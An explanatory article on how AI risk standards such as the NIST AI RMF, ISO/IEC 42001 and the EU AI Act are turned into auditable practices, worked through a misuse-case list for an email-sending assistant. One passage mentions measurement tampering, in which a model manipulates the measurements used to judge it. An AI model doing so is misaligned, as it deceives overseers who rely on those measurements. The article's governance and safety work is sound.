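# How to turn high-level principles in AI standards into actionable risk-management recommendations

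## What AI risk standards contain and what they leave open

AI risk standards set out how an organisation should find, assess and reduce the harms its AI systems could cause. Governments, international standards bodies and industry groups write them, and companies use them to organise their own work, reassure customers and, increasingly, meet legal duties. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, released in January 2023. At the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said it would help organisations that had committed to AI principles "to convert those principles into practice", according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

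Most of the work lies in turning principles into specific actions. An instruction to manage foreseeable misuse gives a developer an aim, but it doesn't specify who should look for misuse, when and how they should look, or what an outsider could later inspect to check that anyone had. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), written at UC Berkeley for the NIST framework, is the most fully documented attempt to supply these details.

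### One aim, written at six levels

People in the field use "principle", "framework" and "standard" loosely, and often call the NIST framework a standard, but the differences matter to anyone who has to act on the text. The table shows how one aim, managing foreseeable misuse, might be worded at each level. The wordings are illustrative, though the practice and the recommendation condense guidance that Barrett and colleagues drafted.

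| Level | What it is | The aim at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad statement of what to achieve | Manage the foreseeable misuse of AI systems. |
| Framework | An organised set of outcomes that each organisation adapts to its own case | The organisation understands and documents how people may use the system, including in ways it did not intend. |
| Standard | A document that a standards body adopts by a formal procedure, with fixed words for duties and advice | The provider shall identify reasonably foreseeable misuse and keep a record of it. |
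| Profile | A set of practices that adapts a general framework to one technology, sector or use | For a general-purpose language model, cover misuse in every sector where customers could build on the model. |
| Practice (or control) | A concrete action or safeguard meant to identify, assess or reduce a risk | List the misuse cases. Note for each whether an adversary could use it to attack the system, or to attack someone else with the system. Review the list at key milestones and at least once a year. |
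| Recommendation | A statement that a named kind of actor should carry out a specific practice | Developers of AI systems should compile and review this list, with security staff taking part. |

These are kinds of text more than successive levels, and a single document can contain several of them. A standard may contain both duties and advice, and the verbs show which is which. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility.

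The practice is much easier to check. Two honest reviewers could disagree for a long time about whether a company "manages misuse". They would have less trouble with the list, because they can ask to see it, check when it was last reviewed and find out whether anyone from security attended. A practice is checkable when a test, or a person reviewing evidence, can establish whether the team carried it out, even if no number is involved.

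### How the NIST framework is built

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks. Manage covers the decisions that follow, including which risks to treat first and whether to release the system. The functions are divided into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories, which are the smallest numbered outcomes. Govern has 19 subcategories, Map has 18, Measure has 22 and Manage has 13. NIST warns that they are not a checklist, and an organisation may pick the ones that suit it.

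Misuse fits most naturally under the Map function, whose first category concerns context. The first subcategory, Map 1.1, describes an outcome in which the organisation has understood and documented the system's intended purposes, its potentially beneficial uses, the relevant laws and norms, and the settings where it will operate. Further considerations include the types of users and the possible negative impacts. The word "misuse" does not appear in Map 1.1 or in any of the other 71 subcategories. Most subcategories also don't specify who should act. The whole of Map 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", and a reader has to work out who determines them.

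The Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for each subcategory. In NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page for the Map function, the entry for Map 1.1 has thirteen suggested actions and a background note that warns organisations to expect misuse of widely deployed tools. The action closest to this warning is to consider "unanticipated purposes" together with experts in human factors and socio-technical systems. This is more useful to a team than the subcategory because it indicates whom to involve. But "consider" is hard to audit, since a team could meet it by thinking about unanticipated purposes for five minutes.

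The same gap exists for risk tolerance, the greatest risk an organisation is willing to accept, where more is at stake. Measure 2.6 requires that a system's remaining risk not exceed the organisation's tolerance before the system goes into use. The main document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), does not prescribe a tolerance, and where no existing guidelines apply it leaves organisations to define a "reasonable" one. NIST's Playbook suggests that they identify a maximum risk above which they will not deploy the system, but gives no method for finding it. NIST lists guidance on such methods as future work. A company could therefore satisfy the text of Measure 2.6 by setting its tolerance high.

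Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The category Govern 3, on workforce diversity, is an obvious candidate for revision. NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes the framework. Much of the literature cites subcategory numbers, so its guidance refers to a text that is about to change. NIST has also been adding profiles. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists one for generative AI, from July 2024, and a concept note of April 2026 for another on critical infrastructure.

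### The other texts a developer meets

The AI documents borrow much of their vocabulary from ISO 31000, an older, general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It offers principles, a framework and a process for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. It is voluntary, and ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification. ISO is preparing a third edition to replace the current one, which dates from 2018. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

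ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies this approach to AI. Any organisation can tailor its guidance on managing AI-specific risks to its own context (ISO/IEC, 2023). Europe adopted the identical text in 2024 as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024). ISO/IEC 23894 too is voluntary, and it contains no requirements for a certifier to audit, although overviews sometimes list it among certifiable standards.

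ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. ISO calls it the first international standard to do so. Adoption is voluntary, and a company can obtain a certificate from an outside body. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets the rules for those bodies. Europe and the United Kingdom adopted the standard in 2026 with no change to its requirements, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). The certificate covers the management system and is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

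The EU AI Act is a law that sorts AI uses into four classes: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and largely free of duties (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*). Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or biometric identification, must run a documented risk management system that covers reasonably foreseeable misuse throughout the system's life. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Like the voluntary texts, it mostly specifies outcomes and processes and leaves the method to technical standards, which European bodies are writing for it.

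The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and those that do can use it to show how they meet duties that are binding whether or not they sign.

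### Why the texts stay general, and who pays for it

Some of this vagueness may come from timidity, but there are also good reasons to keep a standard general, and anyone who tries to draft a more specific one soon discovers them.

AI risk standards leave performance thresholds open partly because their audience is so broad. NIST meant its framework for organisations of every size and in every sector. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation but would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They conclude that a general AI standard can require risk management, testing and documentation but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense across all sectors. Those thresholds belong in sector profiles, for which the general standard should leave room.

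The speed of change in AI is another reason standards leave details open. NIST expects to formally review its January 2023 framework by 2028, so the text may have to stay usable for five years. A named test or a numerical limit would have become outdated in that time. NIST also had few good tests to name, since it lists the lack of agreed, verifiable ways to measure AI risk among the field's problems.

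Standards also stay general because their drafters need agreement. At ISO, a draft international standard passes only if at least 75% of the member bodies that vote approve it (ISO monthly bulletin, 2026). NIST holds no such vote, but it sought input on its framework through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. A bank, a hospital and a chatbot company are unlikely to all accept the same numerical requirement. NIST also chose generality deliberately. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) lists "non-prescriptive" as an attribute the framework should have, and says the framework will provide a catalogue of outcomes instead of uniform requirements.

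The team applying a standard has to work out the details it leaves open. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and its managers have committed to the NIST framework. Someone must decide who will look for misuse, how many cases are enough, what record to keep and which finding would delay the release. Teams elsewhere are answering the same questions from scratch, and their answers will differ. Because the framework lets organisations select among its subcategories, two companies can both truthfully report that they use it while having almost no activities in common. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without a shared method, every provider has to invent its own proof of adequacy, and every assessor has to judge evidence that is hard to compare with evidence from other providers. A team under deadline pressure also has a reason to choose the reading of a vague sentence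 that requires the least work.

More detail does not always make guidance more useful. Barrett and colleagues took as their model a guide from the Open Web Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. The guide shows web developers how to identify and rank ways of abusing an application. Barrett and colleagues also noted that great detail for one industry can make guidance unusable in others, so they aimed for guidance that was detailed enough to act on but general enough to use across industries.

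### How the Berkeley work began

The concept paper that called for a non-prescriptive framework also opened the way for more concrete guidance. NIST released it for comment in December 2021, thirteen months before the framework. The paper listed long-term, improbable, systemic and severe effects among the challenges peculiar to AI, and it explicitly mentioned catastrophic risks to society. It said that work on them should address the aggregate risk from unlikely, high-consequence events and the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. The same paragraph ends with the aim of "actionable guidance that is broadly adoptable". Those two aims conflict, for the reasons above, and the paper offered no guidance on catastrophic risk that was either actionable or broadly adoptable.

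Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke drafted guidance on events that do very great harm at the scale of society, such as a flaw in a single widely used model that causes failures in many high-stakes applications at once. They assumed that NIST might not have the resources to cover the subject in depth in version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, so they wrote passages that the agency could insert into it. They thought a voluntary framework was worth the effort partly because insurers and courts may come to treat its use as a sign of due care.

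Barrett and colleagues set out to write small, simple pieces of guidance on topics where good drafting seemed possible immediately, and to recommend a roadmap of equally important topics that needed more time. They sorted the topics using a published list of criteria. The guidance covered four subjects: unintended uses and misuse, catastrophic factors in the scope of risk assessments, human rights harms, and the reporting of risk factors and incidents. The roadmap included a separate profile for general-purpose AI, which the Berkeley group later wrote, and ways to measure properties such as a system's potential to improve itself.

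The misuse guidance goes well beyond Map 1.1. It specifies when to look for misuse cases (at every major stage, from planning to decommissioning), which departments should take part, and where the results should go, such as the company's risk register. A February 2023 revision, a month after NIST released version 1.0, links these practices to the subcategories they could support. But many lines still begin with "consider" or end with "as appropriate", so even guidance written to be actionable leaves some of its users' questions open.

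The Berkeley work and comparable efforts begin by collecting candidate practices from company documents, research, existing standards and experts. The drafters word each practice so that someone could check it, then decide which are ready and which belong on a roadmap. They rank the remaining practices by the risk addressed, likely effect and cost. They compare the draft with what safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already do, and test it with real developers, sometimes by applying it to a model already on the market. The last steps are adoption by companies, standards bodies or legislators, and revision as the technology changes. How much the practices improve safety is a separate question, since a company can carry out all of them and still release a dangerous system.

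## Where candidate recommendations come from

The Berkeley guidance on misuse draws on almost every kind of source that drafters use. In 2020, Congress directed NIST to write an AI risk framework (Newman, 2023, *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*). When the agency asked for information, UC Berkeley (2021) sent a reply signed by six researchers, three of whom later co-wrote the 2022 guidance. The six argued that a risk assessment confined to a system's intended uses would miss important risks. They asked NIST for "clear, usable guidance" on the rest but did not describe a procedure to fill that gap.

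For their 2022 paper, Barrett and colleagues collected ideas for the procedure from submissions to NIST (their own and other people's), conversations with colleagues and the literature. On misuse, they adapted OpenAI's advice to developers to "think like an adversary". They also pointed to the company's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, an early language model, which listed several categories of possible misuse. Microsoft had published guidance on anticipating harm from intended uses, unintended uses and system errors. The most detailed method came from the web security guide they had used as their model. They suggested replacing its list of web security risks with the attacks in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. The draft EU AI Act contributed the idea of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but had no detailed instructions at that time.

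More people contributed to the later profile on general-purpose models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes virtual workshops, interviews and online drafts open to public comment. In an October 2023 talk, *Future Proof?*, Barrett (2023) counted more than 70 contributors, several workshops and two full public drafts. By that December, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reported more than 100 contributors across industry, government, academia and civil society. Reviewers of the 2022 draft had also filled in a form that asked whether anything critical was missing, so their feedback could add candidate recommendations as well as correct existing ones. Barrett's slides also list "our own judgment" as a source. The headcounts suggest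 broad participation, but they don't show who proposed which practice or how many people commented only on wording.

### What each source is good for

Public consultations are good at turning up topics and objections. Responding is voluntary, so the replies tend to come from organisations with the staff to write them and a stake in the result, and the number that favour a practice mostly reflects who responded. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre, for instance, asked NIST for advice on risks that nobody can yet measure, and wanted that advice not to limit innovation or investment. The first request is helpful, and Barrett and colleagues cite it when they explain why a practice need not produce a number, while the second is one you would expect from a business lobby.

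Legal interpretation can give a vague principle a more specific meaning, one that courts and governments have debated for decades. UC Berkeley proposed interpreting "non-discrimination" through Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, along with the case law and regulations that apply them. This helps a drafter decide what counts as discrimination, but not how to test a language model for it. Legal definitions can also be too narrow. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. A company that based its incident procedure on this definition would miss those harms.

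Research papers often describe a hazard before any company has a procedure for it, but many of the methods they propose are not ready for use. For example, the Berkeley team considered ways to detect measurement tampering, in which a model manipulates the measurements meant to judge it. The team found that even the best method in the early research was not robust, and put the topic on its roadmap.

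Practices that companies already follow are feasible, and the companies' own documents may supply the detail that principles lack. But outsiders see only what companies publish. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found no public information on whether leading labs had emergency response plans or assessed risks before training a model, though the labs may have done both. Published practices can also be short-lived. In their December 2023 article, Barrett and colleagues saw the leadership upheaval at OpenAI as a sign that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support.

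Interviews and closed workshops can bring out obstacles that people would hesitate to put in a public submission. In May 2023, Schuett and colleagues held a workshop where 21 participants discussed what was holding back best practices. One obstacle was liability, because a lab that identifies and discloses a risk could have that information used against it in a lawsuit. A drafter recommending that companies keep written lists of misuse cases needs to know this. But the workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so the drafter can't check whether the point came from someone who had dealt with such a case.

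Workshops also produce a lot of advice that is sound but too general to act on. One speaker in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) said that organisations should establish risk-management policies and procedures and audit them regularly. A drafter using this advice would still have to write the specific practices.

### What experts endorsed in 2023

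Surveys collect opinions from more people and in a form that can be counted. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts, chosen for their knowledge of safety and governance, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half worked at AGI labs, which in this survey included Microsoft and Meta.

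The respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements came from labs' existing practices and announced plans, proposals in the literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues. The mean score was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement while 4.6% disagreed. A majority supported 49 of the 50 statements. Support reached 98% for risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The statement that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models had the lowest mean score, 0.4. The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any that exist drew the most disagreement, 16.2%.

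These figures are weaker evidence than they look. For example, the statement that labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" did not specify who should audit, with what access, or what should happen if a model failed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement. A quarter of those who rated the statement on enterprise risk management answered "I don't know", although it named the NIST framework and ISO 31000 as examples. The researchers suspect that many of them had not heard of either.

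Respondents also suggested 50 practices missing from the list, including whistleblower protection. These suggestions may be more useful than the scores to a drafter looking for candidate recommendations.

The survey records opinion in the spring of 2023. Unlike this survey, later ones asked experts to rank risks or measures, so they had to choose between them. Some of the 2023 survey's items have since become law. Reporting safety incidents scored 1.7 in that survey, and the EU and California now require it of some developers, though Mengesha and colleagues describe the duties as narrow and fragmented.

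### What incident records can show

An incident record describes something that went wrong, so it can reveal a need that no expert or company had mentioned. Barrett and colleagues use incident records this way in the 2025 profile by prompting developers to watch the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for near misses at other organisations.

The collection has large gaps. Its entries come mostly from news stories, and journalists prefer surprising and controversial ones. *From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 study of the AI Incident Database, finds that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A drafter who worked only from these entries would write good rules for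 scandals at famous companies but might have little to offer on slow, diffuse harm elsewhere.

A raw count of entries is also hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, it mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI systems, and how often each use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries concerned one person, while another was based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

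Drafters also need to know what caused an incident, and public records seldom contain enough information to establish that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, which the database attributed to "distributional bias". A developer can't work out from that label what to do differently. Better information may become available, since the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice committed signatories to give authorities the chain of events and a root cause analysis after a serious incident. But Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to consolidate the reports made under the AI Act or share them with the public, so drafters may never see them.

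### The evidence scan: 831 items from 13 documents

By 2025, organisations had published so many lists of AI safeguards that the lists needed sorting. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) did this with a rapid evidence scan, which is quicker and less exhaustive than a systematic review. They started from documents they already had, followed up the references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. They selected 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that they considered foundational and widely discussed. These include the Berkeley profile, the survey by Schuett and colleagues, NIST's generative AI profile, a draft of the EU Code of Practice and a California bill.

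Saeri and colleagues defined a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" and extracted 831 mitigations. They tried using language models, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed items, so people did the final extraction and classification.

Saeri and colleagues drew their categories from both the mitigations themselves and existing schemes. They first extracted and clustered the mitigations in four documents, then tried grouping them by stage of risk management, stage in the system's life cycle, responsible actor, risk addressed, and whether the measure targeted the model or human behaviour. Combining the life cycle stage with the technical-or-human distinction accommodated the most mitigations. They then changed the scheme to fit the remaining ones, tested it on a new document, and went through this cycle three times. The result has 23 subcategories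 in four categories: governance and oversight (248 items), technical and security (101), operational process (295), and transparency and accountability (171).

The scheme covers 815 items, or 98%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Saeri and colleagues adjusted the scheme to fit much of the same material. Of the 16 remaining items, several concern culture, which is hard to turn into a discrete action. Five come from the Berkeley profile, including an instruction to apply risk controls throughout a model's life. That instruction doesn't fit a single category because it lists auditing, red teaming and staged release as examples.

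The items were spread very unevenly, as the largest and smallest subcategories show.

| Subcategory | Items | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
| Environmental impact management | 11 | 5 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
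| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 3 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |

The two columns measure different things. Data governance has nearly six times as many items as whistleblower protection, yet each appears in seven documents. Much of the difference may come from how finely the writers divided their advice. NIST's generative AI profile supplied 203 items and a UK government paper 170, together 45% of the database. Even in the areas with the most items, the counts overstate agreement, since Saeri and colleagues found that writers used "risk management" and "red teaming" for quite different activities.

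In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) later applied the scheme to AI incidents, using a language model to classify the responses reported in news articles. They had to add four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. Depending on the database, 76.9% to 80.5% of the classified entries included at least one response in an added category. Withdrawing or restricting a failed product is a plausible candidate for a recommendation, though denial is not. The comparison suggests that lists written mainly for developers before an incident leave out much of what happens after one.

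### Popularity and effectiveness

Frequent mention and expert agreement show that a practice is popular, but a popular practice may do nothing to reduce risk. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate effectiveness or cost, and they warn that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance. They define a mitigation as something that reduces risk, but in practice they included any item that someone had proposed for that purpose. Popchanovska and colleagues likewise recorded the responses that journalists reported, but did not establish whether those responses worked or even took place.

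The sources also overlap. Barrett and Newman of the Berkeley team responded to the survey, and Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the survey, had commented on the Berkeley team's 2022 paper. The evidence scan drew on both groups' work. It also included NIST's generative AI profile, and version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile incorporates actions from that profile. A practice that appears in three of these documents may therefore have started as one person's idea.

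A standard based on company practice may also require only what companies already do. The survey gives this worry some support. Red teaming and pre-deployment risk assessment, two of its most popular items, were already established at leading labs, and lab staff gave higher scores overall (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). Schuett and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that people closer to the technology support the practices more, but one would also expect it if the list suited the labs. However, the list also included a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, which the labs did not appear to have, and these still scored 1.3 or 1.4.

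Drafters collect candidate practices mainly to avoid missing something important. Few practices come with good evidence of their effect, so requiring such evidence at this stage would leave a very short list. Popularity doesn't prove that a practice works, but it suggests that developers might accept it and that wording for it already exists. A subcategory with few candidates, such as conflict of interest protections, is a reason to look harder. Company practice can show what is feasible without settling how much to require, provided that drafters also look at incidents, the law and older safety-critical industries.

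This reply holds only if the counts are not used to rank the candidates. If someone argues that testing matters more than whistleblower protection because it has 127 items against 10, the objection is correct. Drafters must also remember where each candidate came from, so that nobody later assumes a safeguard is proven because its wording is common.

### What record each candidate should carry

Existing records only partly show where recommendations come from and which risks they address. The "Resources" column beside the Berkeley profile's guidance lists relevant publications, but often doesn't show which publication supports which line. The evidence scan gives each item an identifier, a name and a description, taken word for word where possible. Only seven of its 13 source documents explicitly link their mitigations to particular risks.

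A fuller record would also note who stood to gain or lose, what the drafters changed, and how strong the evidence is. A good model for rating the evidence is the four levels Mengesha and colleagues use when estimating harm: direct measurement, a combination of indirect measures, expert judgement, and abstention where even experts cannot give a usable range. The table adapts these levels and fills in the record for the Berkeley misuse list.

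| Field | What to record | Entry for the misuse list |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Exact words, document, version and date | Web security guide (2021), OpenAI safety advice (2020), draft EU AI Act (2021) |
| Kind of source | Consultation, research, company practice, expert, incident or law | Security guidance, company practice, draft law |
| Proposer's interest | Who proposed it, and whether they would bear the cost | Academic researchers, who would not have to carry it out |
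| Shared origins | People or text that the sources have in common | OpenAI is behind both the advice and the GPT-2 example |
| Risk addressed | The specific harm or failure | Harm from uses the designers did not intend |
| Drafters' changes | What they added, cut or inferred | Attacks on AI systems in place of web security risks |
| Evidence of effect | Measured, indirect, expert judgement or none | Expert judgement |

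Such a record is useful when a source changes, though it takes time to keep and most of the entries in its last row will be disappointing. The Berkeley profile's glossary cites a computing threshold from Executive Order 14110, a US order on AI safety, as one way to identify the most advanced models. The government rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the month version 1.1 of the profile came out, and Barrett and colleagues could only add a footnote saying they had finished drafting before then. With a record for each candidate, they could have searched for every line that relied on the order and decided which ones to keep.

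## Turning a principle into a practice that can be checked

A candidate practice can be too vague to carry out even if its origin is thoroughly documented. Software security had this problem long before AI did. The *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which the Berkeley team used as its model, gives "The application must be secure" as an example of a requirement too generic to help a development team.

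Bisconti and Galisai describe the remedy for AI law as breaking each principle down into tasks, artefacts (the documents and records the tasks produce) and checks. A drafter who does this in full has to settle eight things.

| Item | Question to settle | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | What is the broad aim? | Nobody notices when the practice drifts away from its purpose. |
| Outcome | What should be true when the work is finished? | The team stays busy without finishing anything. |
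| Hazard or failure | What harm or error should the practice prevent? | Nobody can judge whether a substitute would work as well. |
| Practice | What does someone actually do? | Every team invents its own version. |
| Responsible person | Who does it, and who answers for it? | Everyone assumes that a colleague did it. |
| Timing | When does it happen, and what triggers a repeat? | The work happens after the decision it should have informed. |
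| Evidence | What record or result remains afterwards? | An auditor has to take the team's word for it. |
| Test | Which finding means pass, and which means fail? | Two auditors reach different verdicts on the same evidence. |

The hazard is the easiest item to skip, since a practice can sound sensible without one. Suppose a draft tells developers to review their list of misuse cases every year. If the worry is that attackers keep inventing new techniques, a review after each update of a public attack catalogue would work better than a fixed date. If it is that the product keeps gaining features, the review should follow each new feature. Developers can't choose between these schedules without knowing which hazard the review addresses. Bisconti and Galisai want each hazard to be traceable to its controls, and each control to the activities that verify it.

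### From Map 1.1 to a list of misuse cases

In six weeks, a hypothetical company will release an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can answer a business's email, read web pages and run code. The principle is to manage foreseeable misuse. The corresponding outcome, Map 1.1, is that the company understands and documents the assistant's purposes, users and possible impacts. Barrett and colleagues attach most of their misuse guidance to this subcategory and suggest Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts, as an alternative.

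The hazard is harm from uses that the designers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues define a misuse case broadly, as any way in which an adversary or an intended user could misuse the system, deliberately or by accident. This includes a customer who has the assistant write phishing emails and a clinic receptionist who asks it for a drug dose. Malice and accident belong together here because the same safeguard often covers both. For example, a program with input validation accepts only inputs that meet set criteria, regardless of who sent them or why. A company may treat the two separately as long as it covers both.

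Product developers, operations staff, user experience specialists, security staff, and policy and ethics staff search for misuse cases. Marketing and sales staff help with a parallel search for beneficial uses. Barrett and colleagues also suggest inviting researchers, who know what the model can do, and outsiders, who may raise concerns that employees would miss. But the guidance doesn't make any one person responsible for the list. NIST prompts organisations to document who is responsible for maintaining and monitoring a system, so the invented company makes its head of product security responsible for the list.

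The team can start from existing catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS and the older MITRE ATT&CK, which covers cyberattacks in general. It can also use Microsoft's list of ways machine learning can fail and an appendix to NIST's guide to information security risk assessments, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Most of these catalogues come from computer security, so a team that used nothing else would probably find many ways to attack the assistant but few ways to use it against other people. For that kind of misuse, Barrett and colleagues point to published examples, such as the misuse categories in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The company should also give staff and outsiders a way to report misuse, such as a web form or a hotline, and protect people who make reports.

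The search continues through every stage of the system's life, and the team revisits the list at planned milestones or after a set interval, such as a year, whichever comes first. The invented company's next milestone is the release.

### Adapting the web-security guide

Barrett and colleagues ask for little in the list beyond the cases and their key characteristics. For a more detailed procedure, they refer developers to OWASP, whose method centres on a workshop of about four hours. Someone from the business side explains a feature of the application. People experienced in breaking into systems propose attacks on it, and a security specialist suggests a countermeasure for each. Technical leads judge whether the countermeasure is feasible. The people who proposed the attacks rate the risk with a standard calculator, and risk staff adjust the rating to match the effect on the business. The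 group then decides whether to address the attack or accept the risk, and records its reasons if it accepts the risk.

The guide also describes a simple way to generate cases by inserting "no" or "not" wherever it fits in a statement of normal use. For example, "the assistant emails people who have contacted the business" becomes "the assistant emails people who have not contacted the business", which roughly describes spam.

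An AI team can keep most of this procedure. Barrett and colleagues replaced the list of web attacks with MITRE ATLAS and added the distinction between attacks on the system and attacks that use it. The risk rating also needs adapting, because OWASP's calculator scores software flaws, and an assistant that writes a persuasive phishing email may have no such flaw. A team could instead use the five-level impact scale that Barrett and colleagues adapted from NIST, which runs from "very low" to "very high". On that scale, significant financial loss is a "moderate" impact, while loss of life is at least "high". An entry in the adapted list might look like this.

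| Column | Origin of the column | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | OWASP | MISUSE_014 |
| Feature | OWASP | Writing and sending email |
| Misuse | OWASP | A customer has the assistant send personalised phishing emails |
| Direction | Berkeley | Use of the system to attack other people |
| Intent | Berkeley | Malicious |
| Catalogue reference | OWASP, with ATLAS as the catalogue | The matching ATLAS entry, or "none" |
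| Impact | OWASP, with the Berkeley scale | Moderate |
| Countermeasure | OWASP | The assistant can email only people who have written to the business |
| Decision | OWASP | To address |
| Owner and next review | Added here | Head of product security, before release |

The misuse cases then go into the company's risk register, its running list of known risks. Unlike the product team's misuse list, the register can reach people with the power to delay a release or pay for a safeguard. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how registers from lower levels of an organisation feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders can provide oversight and resources. A company with sixty misuse cases might combine them into a few register entries, as long as the identifiers let someone trace each case.

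After the workshop, OWASP's procedure makes each case the group chose to address an acceptance criterion, which the feature must meet before the team can call it finished. Programmers put the case's identifier in the code that handles it, so a short script can find any cases that nobody has handled. Automated tests, run daily or after every change, can reveal when someone has accidentally removed a safeguard.

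### The auditor's check

The Berkeley guidance has no pass-or-fail test for the misuse list, so the company or its auditor has to write one. This version is an example, and another company might reasonably choose different numbers.

1. Ask for the list and its history of changes. The company fails if its last review was more than twelve months ago, or if a release or other planned milestone passed without a review.
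2. Read the attendance record for the last review. The company fails if nobody from security or nobody from product development took part.
3. Go through the tactics in the edition of MITRE ATLAS that the team used. For each one, the team should have recorded a misuse case or a reason why the tactic does not apply.
4. Draw ten misuse cases at random and trace their identifiers to the risk register. Each needs a rating, an owner and a decision. An accepted risk also needs a reason and the name of the person who accepted it.
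5. For each case in the sample that the company decided to address, ask for the result of a test on the released version.

The company passes only if it meets all five conditions. The sample of ten is a compromise between reliability and effort. If a fifth of the entries in a long list were missing from the register, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). A sample of twenty would cut that to about 1% but take twice the work.

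Two auditors with the same documents should usually reach the same verdict. They are most likely to disagree over ATLAS, because one may accept any written reason for dismissing a tactic while the other rejects a poor one.

### Measurable, or at least documentable

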